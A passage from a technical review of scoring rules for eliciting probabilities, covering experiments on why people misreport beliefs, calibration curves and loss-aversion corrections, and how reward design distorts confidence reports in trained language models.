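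These are the same payoffs as under the binarized rule. When the chance of red is 20%, the pair that gives a 96% chance of winning on blue and 36% on red has the highest overall chance of winning, 84%, compared with 75% for the equal pair.

Most people did not choose the best pair. When red had a 20% chance, 51% chose a pair with more equal chances and 20% chose a pair with less equal ones, so at most 30% chose the best. When red had a 30% chance, at most 43% did. Nobody had told these participants which choice was best, so their errors are not directly comparable with those in the forecasting task. But the preference for similar chances under both colours appeared even though nobody asked participants about their beliefs.

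### Confusion, small costs and two-stage lotteries

A small misreport lowers the chance of winning very little. Someone who knows that red has a probability of 0.8 has an 84% chance of winning if they report 0.8, 83% if they report 0.7 and 80% if they report 0.6. With an $8 prize, reporting 0.7 instead of 0.8 costs eight cents on average. It raises the chance of winning from 36% to 51% if blue occurs, and lowers it only from 96% to 91% if red occurs.

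The small penalty for misreporting cannot be the whole explanation. Students who saw no numbers faced an equally small penalty but misreported far less. Also, if students were merely indifferent, they would err equally often in both directions. Some other motive or mistake must make misreporting attractive.

One such mistake is failing to combine the two stages of the lottery. A person has to weight the chance of winning under each colour by the probability of that colour. Someone who only compares a gain of 15 points with a loss of 5 will move their report towards the centre. Healy proves that honesty is best under every rescaled version of the binarized quadratic rule only if the person combines the stages using exactly this probability weighting.

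Students entered a belief into the calculator, which combined the stages and showed the overall chance of winning for every report. Misreports for probabilities other than 0.5 fell from 52.8% to 39.8% and no longer tended towards the centre. From these rates, Danz and colleagues attribute about 25% of the full-information group's misreports to failure to combine the stages. They attribute 38% to the task itself, since a fifth of reports were wrong even without numbers, and the remaining 37% to other features of the incentives.

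The 25% may be too low. In the calculator group, students who scored well on a test of reflective thinking misreported less often, which suggests that others did not make full use of the tool. The calculator also showed how little a misreport would lower the chance of winning the prize, which could have encouraged some of the remaining errors.

Hedging could account for part of the other 37%. Several students wrote afterwards that they had stayed near 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of winning. Ordinary risk aversion does not explain this, because reporting near 50% does not make the final payment any safer, and measured risk attitudes did not predict who misreported. A larger prize would help separate hedging from indifference, since it raises the cost of a misreport without changing the chances of winning. However, Danz and colleagues kept the prize at $8 in all of these groups.

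### Shorter descriptions, simpler choices and no payment

The group with a brief description learned that the computer draws two random numbers between 0 and 1. If the event happens, the student wins when the report is above the smaller number. If it does not happen, the student wins when the report is below the larger one. A report r lies below both numbers with probability (1 − r)² and above both with probability r², so the chance of winning is 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it does not, as under the binarized quadratic rule.

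This description gives a mathematically minded person enough to work out the incentives, but does not show the trade-off. Misreporting was 24.5%, close to the rate without any description. A paymaster could therefore truthfully say that honesty gives the best chance, describe the two draws and offer the full numbers on request. When Danz and colleagues offered the full numbers to the 60 students who had seen none, only one accepted.

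They are uneasy about this solution because incentives should encourage honesty, and these incentives work best when people do not see them clearly. The solution may also fail for forecasters who return week after week, because the feedback group reached the full-information group's rate of misreporting after only a few rounds.

Replacing the binarized rule with random thresholds, a procedure economists call the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak (BDM) mechanism, does not necessarily help. Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, found that revealing the BDM mechanism's incentives also increased misreports. Subjects spent the same time on the task whether or not they saw the incentives, and Sun attributes the errors to misunderstanding. In a 2024 review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson conclude that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs all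 fail such tests.

Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, recommends presenting the thresholds as a list of simple choices. Row 40, for example, offers either $8 if the event happens or a 40% chance of $8. The person chooses in every row, and the organiser pays one row at random. Someone who prefers the better option in each row has no reason to misreport and doesn't need to combine the two stages of the lottery. But the incentive is weaker, since reporting 0.7 instead of 0.8 lowers the chance of winning by only half a percentage point.

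A coarser question can make errors reduce the chance of winning much more. If the organiser asks only which colour is more likely and pays for a correct guess, someone who gives one colour a probability of 0.8 but names the other cuts their chance of winning from 80% to 20%. Danz and colleagues suggest such questions when a study does not need an exact probability. Niederle and Vesterlund had used one, paying students for guessing their rank correctly. A 2022 study of 263 students used the same question and again found the gap in confidence between men and women.

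Another option is to reduce the risk itself. Oechssler and Sofianos cite experiments in which most subjects behaved as if risk neutral when they received the average result of many draws. A forecast event happens only once, so a paymaster would have to average scores over many independent questions instead.

Unpaid reports may be good enough in some settings. A research blog post, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, summarises an online comparison in which unpaid reports were at least as accurate as paid ones, and cheaper. People with better numerical skills made fewer errors under the BDM mechanism, but the binarized rule performed poorly at every skill level. Results from earlier laboratory studies that Danz and colleagues cite had favoured payment. Payment may still be worthwhile when forecasters have to gather evidence, because none of the urn tasks required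 much work.

### What carries over to learning systems

A system that learns from sampled rewards does not have to combine the stages of a lottery to calculate the overall chance of winning, which people struggle to do. If it tries a report on many similar questions, its average reward approaches that chance. An error equivalent to people's arises only if the designer applies a curved function to the chance of winning on each question before averaging over outcomes. The system also has no incentive to hedge unless its objective creates one.

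Reports close to the honest one lose little expected reward, which is a problem for learning systems too. If the belief is 0.8, it takes about 260 questions to distinguish a report of 0.8 from one of 0.7 at two standard errors when the reward is the quadratic score. It takes about 7,900 when each report gets a separate lottery draw, and about 2,800 when the reports share a draw. Students could not have learned the difference from wins and losses in ten rounds, but a learning system can with enough training data.

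Only some of the ways people misunderstand the task apply to AI systems. A trained system has no payment instructions to misread, although a language model can still misunderstand the question or give an invalid answer. If an engineer describes the payment in a prompt instead of training the model, the model has to reason about the lottery from a description, as the students did. The experiments on people do not show how it would respond, but the engineer can easily run the same test by giving the model known probabilities, with and without the numerical incentives, and comparing its reports.

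## Measuring the distortion on known probabilities and correcting for it

To find out how a person or model responds to a score, one can ask about events with known chances, such as dice rolls or draws from an urn, and plot the average report against the true chance. Honest reports lie on the diagonal. If the reports depart from it systematically, the shape of the curve narrows down the possible causes. One can then estimate beliefs from later reports by inverting the curve.

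Testing on known probabilities also takes less data. The right probability for a dice roll is known before the roll, so an examiner can measure the error in every report. For real events, the examiner can judge a forecast only by how often such events happen, and it takes about 340 events forecast at 0.7 to check their frequency to within 0.05 at two standard errors.

### Reading the curve

| Shape of the reports | Likely causes | Where one can recover the belief |
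|---|---|---|
| Smooth pull towards 0.5 | Concave utility or reward transformation, variance penalty | Everywhere |
| Flat stretch at 0.5, with a pull towards it on both sides | Loss aversion in people, CVaR on single questions in learning systems | Outside the flat stretch |
| Smooth push towards 0 and 1 | Convex utility or reward transformation | Everywhere, if the reports are precise enough |
| Honest in the middle, then empty bands and spikes at 0 and 1 | Score floor | In the middle |
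| Only 0 and 1, or the most extreme reports allowed | High score floor, division by the group's spread, linear score | Nowhere |
| Very different reports on the same question, many of them 0 or 1 | Training on the best of several attempts | Nowhere |
| Honest in the middle, with pile-ups at two values such as 0.1 and 0.9 | Score cap, CVaR over a whole batch | Between the pile-ups |
| Whole curve above or below the diagonal | Outcome weight, stake in the event | Everywhere, if no weight is zero |
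| Scatter without a pattern | Misunderstanding, inattention, unfinished training | On average at best |

Where a row lists several causes, the examiner can change one feature of the set-up and measure again. In a training system, this means removing the steps between the score and the update one at a time. With people, the examiner can change the stakes. Under exponential utility, larger payments pull reports further towards 0.5. But in the loss-aversion model in Offerman and Palley's *Lossed in translation*, multiplying all payments or adding a fixed fee leaves reports unchanged, because people judge each payment against what they expected to receive.

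### From the curve to a corrected belief

*A truth serum for non-bayesians* (Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2009) uses such a curve to correct reports. The method does not require an estimate of the person's utility function. Suppose someone reports 0.75 for a draw with a known chance of 0.9, and also reports 0.75 for rain tomorrow under the same payment rule. The corrected estimate of their belief in rain is 0.9, because both events led to the same report.

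The experiment had 93 subjects and two parts, which Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues describe in their experimental instructions. In the first part, subjects judged 100 statements about stocks. For each, they saw a graph of a real Amsterdam stock price from January to June of an unnamed past year, and gave the probability that the price was inside a coloured area on 31 December. In the second part, they judged 20 statements about two ten-sided dice, such as that the result would be between 1 and 25. Both parts used the same quadratic score, from 0 to 10,000 points.

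One group was paid for a single randomly drawn statement, at 500 points to the euro, so one report could earn up to €20. Two other groups were paid for all 120 statements, at 60,000 points to the euro, so each report could earn at most 17 cents. Always answering 50% would have earned €15 under either scheme, but each report carried much more risk under the first, so a curve measured under one scheme may not fit the other.

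On the dice questions, subjects reported exactly 50% about three times as often as they should have, 15.3% of the time instead of 5%. The dice reports give the correction curve, and inverting that curve corrects the stock reports.

Nobody knows the true probability of the stock statements, but one can check whether the beliefs are consistent. The probabilities of an area's two parts should add up to the probability of the whole area. Risk aversion alone can make reports violate this rule. When asked separately about three equally likely price ranges, the earlier forecaster with the logarithmic score, exponential utility and λ = 1 states 0.41 for each, and these reports add up to 1.24.

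Correction reduced this non-additivity in the experiment but did not remove it. The rest may come from inconsistent beliefs or from people treating unknown probabilities differently from known ones, and the corrected number does not distinguish between these causes.

Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015), in *Belief elicitation*, also found that correcting for risk aversion made reports more additive, in their case for beliefs in a two-player game. However, unpaid reports were as accurate and as additive as those from five incentivised methods. The paid reports were better only at predicting the players' own behaviour. It therefore makes sense to check whether payment is needed before planning a long series of calibration questions.

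### An inversion in numbers

The forecaster with λ = 1 would produce this calibration curve:

| Known chance | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

If the forecaster later reports 0.75 for a real event, the examiner finds 0.75 in the bottom row and reads off a belief of 0.9. A report of 0.78 falls about halfway between 0.75 and 0.81, so a straight line between the corresponding beliefs, 0.90 and 0.95, gives 0.92. The exact formula gives 0.93.

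Errors in the report matter more where the curve is flatter. Near 0.5 the report rises only half as fast as the belief, so an error of two percentage points in the report becomes four in the estimate. Near certainty the curve is steep, but it bends sharply, so interpolating between points can be inaccurate. A report of 0.90 corresponds to a belief of 0.988, but a straight line between the last two points gives 0.973, which raises the estimated chance that the event will not happen from 1.2% to 2.7%. Extra calibration questions near 0 and 1 are therefore useful for studying rare events.

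Real curves are less tidy. In *Is the quadratic scoring rule behaviorally incentive compatible?*, a forerunner of the method, Sonnemans and Offerman (2001) had 21 subjects choose among 21 pairs of payments at each of nine known chances, then joined each subject's choices with straight lines. One subject's curve rose from 62.5% at a chance of 60% to 77.5% at 70%, so a report of 70% was corrected to a belief of 65%. The same subject gave the extreme report at a known chance of 90%, so a report of 100% could mean anything from 90% to 100%, and they took the middle value.

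Three subjects were excluded because their curves fell at some point, which meant that one report could match several beliefs. An examiner can exclude fewer people by asking each calibration question more than once and fitting the best curve that never falls.

### Why some people report one half so often

Under the quadratic score, reporting 0.5 carries no risk. Moving the report slightly above 0.5, by an amount d, gains about d if the event happens and loses about d if it does not. To someone with a smooth utility curve, such small gains and losses matter equally, so any belief above 0.5 is reason enough to move. A loss-averse person gives the loss λ times as much weight as the gain, and moves only if

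q > λ(1 − q), or q > λ/(1 + λ).

With λ = 2.4, a typical estimate, this threshold is 0.71. A person with any belief between 0.29 and 0.71 therefore reports 0.5, and a correction curve cannot recover the belief from that report.

*Comonotonic Proper Scoring Rules to Measure Ambiguity and Subjective Beliefs* (Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker, 2011) shows that rank-dependent utility can produce a flat stretch without loss aversion. A pessimistic person may give the better payment a decision weight below one half even when it is slightly more likely than the worse one, and so be unwilling to bet on either the event or its opposite. In the paper's example, with square-root utility and a standard weighting function, beliefs between 0.43 and 0.57 all lead to a report of 0.5.

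The flat stretch arises because the better-paying outcome switches at a report of 0.5, from the event not happening to the event happening. Kothiyal and colleagues remove the switch by adding 1 to the payment for the event happening, which becomes 2 − (1 − r)² instead of 1 − (1 − r)². The payment for the event not happening stays at 1 − r². The event now always pays at least as much as its opposite, so the same outcome receives the pessimistic weight at every report.

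A risk-neutral person would ignore the constant, but the person in the example does not. Beliefs of 0.43, 0.50 and 0.57 now lead to reports of about 0.34, 0.38 and 0.42. The raw reports are further from the beliefs than before, but they differ from one another, so a correction curve can recover the beliefs. The constant should therefore be used only with a correction.

The examiner records the report for the event of interest, finds a known chance that produces the same report under the same amended payment, and takes that chance as the belief. The constant also lets the examiner measure the lower half of the curve directly, as the bonus does in Carvalho's method. Offerman and colleagues had no such constant, so they had to assume that beliefs in an event and its opposite add up to one.

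The score must be bounded, because no constant can offset an infinite loss. The logarithmic score is bounded once reports are clamped away from 0 and 1. Kothiyal and colleagues did not test their amended score experimentally, and their theory covers only payments that people do not regard as losses.

### Shrinking the losses beforehand

An organiser can also adjust the payments beforehand instead of correcting the reports afterwards, as Carvalho does with tailored scores. If the only distortion is that people give losses λ times the weight of gains, the organiser can cancel it by dividing every loss by λ, which applies the rule for outcome weights in reverse.

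Offerman and Palley apply this idea to the quadratic score and treat the guaranteed payment for reporting 0.5 as the dividing line between gains and losses. In their experiment that payment was €12. Under the ordinary score, a report of 0.8 paid €14.52 if the event happened and €7.32 if it did not, a loss of €4.68. Their version divides losses by 3.7, which reduces this loss to €1.26. They calculated the divisor from earlier estimates of people's preferences. It is larger than 2.4 because it also allows for the curvature of utility and for probability weighting.

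They tested the rule on 183 students in Amsterdam. In each of 20 rounds, students reported the chance that a random whole number would fall in a given range, which they could work out exactly. One round, drawn at random, determined the payment. In the table, bias is how many percentage points too close to 50% the reports were on average.

| Payment rule | Students | Bias towards 50% | Reports of exactly 50% | Average error, in points |
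|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quadratic score | 45 | 12.0 | 39.8% | 12.9 |
| Moderate reduction of losses | 42 | 5.7 | 23.5% | 8.5 |
| Full reduction of losses | 46 | −1.0 | 10.1% | 7.9 |
| Reduction fitted to each student | 50 | 3.9 | 16.0% | 9.4 |

Honest students would have reported 50% in one round out of twenty. When the true chance was 45% or 55%, students paid by the ordinary score reported 50% in 62.2% of cases, compared with 22.8% under the full reduction.

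Fitting the divisor to each student did not help. Compared with using one divisor for everyone, it made the bias significantly larger and the average error slightly larger, though the difference in error was not significant. Each student's divisor came from a single choice among 12 coin tosses, which is a noisy measure of loss aversion. Asking more questions might improve the measure, although Offerman and Palley expect little gain.

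The common divisor corrects the group's shared bias but leaves individual errors in place. Even after the full reduction, the typical report was still eight points from the truth. The correction is therefore good enough for comparing group averages, but less suitable for relying on one expert.

The adjustment also distorts the reports of anyone who doesn't need it. For a risk-neutral reporter, dividing losses by 3.7 multiplies the believed odds of the more likely outcome by 3.7. Someone who believes the probability is 0.6 then reports 0.85, and nobody who is risk-neutral reports a value between 0.21 and 0.79. In the individually fitted group, 7 of the 50 students made the choice that indicates risk neutrality. A learning system that maximises its average reward is also risk-neutral, so an engineer should not copy this rule from experiments on people.

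### Estimating risk attitudes and beliefs together

Calibration questions use the same task and the same payment as the forecasts. When that is impractical, an analyst can measure risk attitudes with separate gambles and estimate beliefs from the gamble choices and the forecasts together. *Estimating Subjective Probabilities* (Andersen, Fountain and colleagues, 2010) reports doing this with 140 students in Florida in the week before the 2008 US presidential election.

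Each student made 45 choices between pairs of lotteries with known chances and prizes of up to $100. They also gave probabilities for several events, with up to $100 at stake under either the quadratic or the linear score. The analysis assumes a formula for utility, then estimates its parameters, the student's belief about each event and a rate of random error by finding the values that make all the observed choices most probable. The lottery choices mainly determine the utility curve, and the reports then determine the beliefs.

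| Event | Average report | Belief, assuming expected utility | Belief, assuming rank-dependent utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Democrat wins | 71% | 80% | 93% |
| The winner leads the popular vote by at least 5 points | 59% | 62% | 65% |
| The winner leads the popular vote by at least 10 points | 28% | 18% | 5% |

The correction is largest for events far from 50%. For these events, which theory of choice is assumed matters as much as whether to correct at all. Rank-dependent utility fit the lottery choices better. The prediction-market probability of a Democratic win that week was about 85%, which is between the two corrected figures and so does not show which is better.

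Estimates of this kind have wide error bands. One version of the estimate for the five-point lead was 0.730 with a standard error of 0.079, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.58 to 0.88. When Andersen and colleagues treated the students' risk attitudes as known exactly, the standard error fell to 0.054 and the interval narrowed to between 0.62 and 0.84. An analyst who plugs in a published figure for risk aversion therefore understates the uncertainty in the estimate.

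The analyst can measure risk attitudes in people other than the forecasters, provided they come from the same population. The correction makes even an improper score usable. After applying it, Andersen and colleagues found no significant difference between the linear and quadratic scores, and they consider the linear score easier to explain. However, the result is an estimate for a group and gives little information about any one forecaster.

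### Testing a training set-up

An engineer can calculate much of the curve for a learning system before training starts, because the code contains every step from score to update. A short program takes each belief from 0.01 to 0.99, in steps of 0.01, and tries every report in the same range. For each report, it computes the score under both outcomes, applies every clip, transformation and bonus in the same order as the training code, and averages the two results, weighted by the belief. It then keeps the report with the highest average. There are fewer than 10,000 pairs of belief and report to check.

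Searching the whole range matters because distortions can offset each other. Suppose the reward is the square root of the quadratic score 1 − (y − r)², after the score is floored at 0.3. The square root pulls reports towards 0.5, and the floor pushes them towards 0 and 1. A belief of 0.78 leads to a report of 0.72, but a belief of 0.79 leads to a report of 1. If beliefs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the average belief is 0.75 and the average report is 0.78. An engineer who compared only average confidence with average accuracy would see this gap of three percentage points and conclude that the system was almost honest.

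Some objectives have no fixed best report because the value of one report depends on the others. This is true of objectives that divide by a group's spread, take the best of several attempts or compute CVaR over a batch. For these objectives, the engineer has to simulate training. The simulation can replace the language model with a table that has one adjustable probability for each possible report, as in Bereket and Leskovec's synthetic test, and it runs in minutes. It should be run from several different starting sets of reports, since the starting point may affect where training ends.

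A small run with the real model comes next, on synthetic questions with known chances. Several details decide whether the test is informative:

- The chances should cover the whole range, with extra questions near 0.5, 0 and 1, where floors, caps and flat stretches show up.
- A random draw should determine each recorded outcome. A model that sees the same question repeatedly may memorise its outcome, so there should be many different questions with the same chance.
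- The synthetic questions must be part of training. A model may know from its earlier training that 63 red balls in 100 means 0.63, and go on reporting this correctly while the new reward makes it overconfident about everything else.
- A second model should train on the same questions with the plain quadratic score and no other changes. If both models misreport, the fault probably lies in the data or the length of training, and not in the reward.

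The engineer should judge the result by reliability, measured here as the distance between reported and known probabilities. Accuracy is not a suitable measure, because it hardly changed when the reports of Bereket and Leskovec's model moved to the extremes. The spread of reports at each known probability is also worth plotting, because an average report of 0.7 may come from a model that always reports 0.7 or from one that reports 1 seven times out of ten and 0 otherwise.

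### Recalibration after training

When retraining is too expensive, an engineer can correct the model's reported probabilities instead. Recalibration fits a curve that maps reported probabilities to observed frequencies, using events the model was not trained on, and then applies the curve to every later report. One common form converts the report to log odds, multiplies by one constant and adds another.

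This form exactly reverses two of the distortions described earlier. Exponential utility with the logarithmic score divides the log odds by 1 + λ, so multiplying by 1 + λ restores them. For example, a report of 0.75 has log odds of 1.10. If λ = 1, the correction doubles this to 2.20, the log odds of 0.9. An outcome weight adds a constant to the log odds, which the engineer can subtract. For other distortions, a flexible curve that never falls is safer.

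No recalibration curve can separate beliefs that led to the same report. In Bereket and Leskovec's synthetic task, recalibration would change reports of 0.99 and 0.01 to about 0.75 and 0.25. The calibration error would fall to almost zero, but success rates of 0.55 and 0.95 would still get the same report. With success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average squared error would fall from 0.245 to 0.188, while honest reports would give 0.167. About a quarter of the excess error would remain, and the calibration error would not reflect it. An engineer should therefore check the average squared error after recalibrating, and how many different values the model reports.

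Correction should also come after scoring. Suppose an organiser corrects the reports of the forecaster with λ = 1 and then pays according to the corrected figures. With a belief of 0.9, the forecaster does best when the corrected figure is 0.75, so they now report 0.63 instead of 0.75. The corrected figure is still well below their belief. The same incentive arises when a model continues training on its own recalibrated reports.

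### When a curve carries over to new questions

A correction curve assumes that people distort a belief of 0.9 about the stock market exactly as they distort a known 0.9 chance on a roll of dice. Andersen and colleagues point out that Offerman and colleagues' method relies on this, and on the same person facing the same task and incentives when reporting both. Someone who dislikes unknown probabilities may hedge more on stocks than on dice. A stake in the event also makes the two distortions differ, because people have no such stake in the dice.

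The curve also depends on the form of the question, so calibration questions should have the same number of possible answers as the real ones. Experience also affects the curve. Within ten rounds, feedback changed how the students in Danz and colleagues' experiment reported probabilities. An organiser who employs forecasters for months should mix a few calibration questions into each batch and use them to measure the curve again.

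A model's curve is specific to the version of the network and the kind of question used to fit it. Further training or a new prompt can change the curve. A curve fitted to short factual questions may fail on long forecasting tasks, where the model might be overconfident for a different reason.

### Distorted incentives or mistaken beliefs

A forecaster whose 90% forecasts come true 70% of the time may be exaggerating or may sincerely believe those forecasts. We can't tell which from outcomes alone, but we can by asking the forecaster to report known probabilities, which leave little room for mistaken beliefs. If the forecaster reports these honestly but gives overconfident forecasts of real events, the problem is probably their beliefs, which a different payment rule will not fix.

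In Sonnemans and Offerman's experiment, subjects saw 20 tosses of a coin that was equally likely to be fair or false, where a false coin repeated its previous result 70% of the time. They then reported the probability that the coin was false. Their reports averaged 60.8%, but correct use of the evidence would have given 45.9%. Correcting for each subject's attitude to risk lowered the average only to 60.3%, so the score caused very little of the 15-point error. Nearly all of it came from subjects seeing streaks as evidence of a false coin.

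The score did little harm in that experiment, perhaps because each report was worth at most 1.25 guilders, or about 56 US cents. Offerman and Palley found a bias of 12 points when up to €12 depended on one report. The studies differed in other ways too, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the stakes. Still, a bias measured in one set-up should not be assumed in another.

Ignorance looks different from both exaggeration and false belief. A forecaster who knows nothing about individual events, but knows that 30% of them happen, does best to report 0.3 every time. These reports are perfectly calibrated but give almost no help in telling which events are more likely. On a plot against real outcomes they form a single point on the diagonal, whereas in a flat stretch caused by loss aversion the forecaster reports 0.5 even when the events happen 35% or 65% of the time. Dice questions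 separate the two cases, because the ignorant forecaster will report a known chance of 0.65 as 0.65 rather than 0.5.

To separate the effect of the reward from what the model has learned, an engineer can train two copies of the same starting network on the same questions, one with the suspect reward and one with the plain quadratic score. If the copies rank events equally well but only the first is overconfident, the reward is responsible. If both are overconfident on new questions but well calibrated on familiar ones, the model has overfitted the training questions and needs more varied data.
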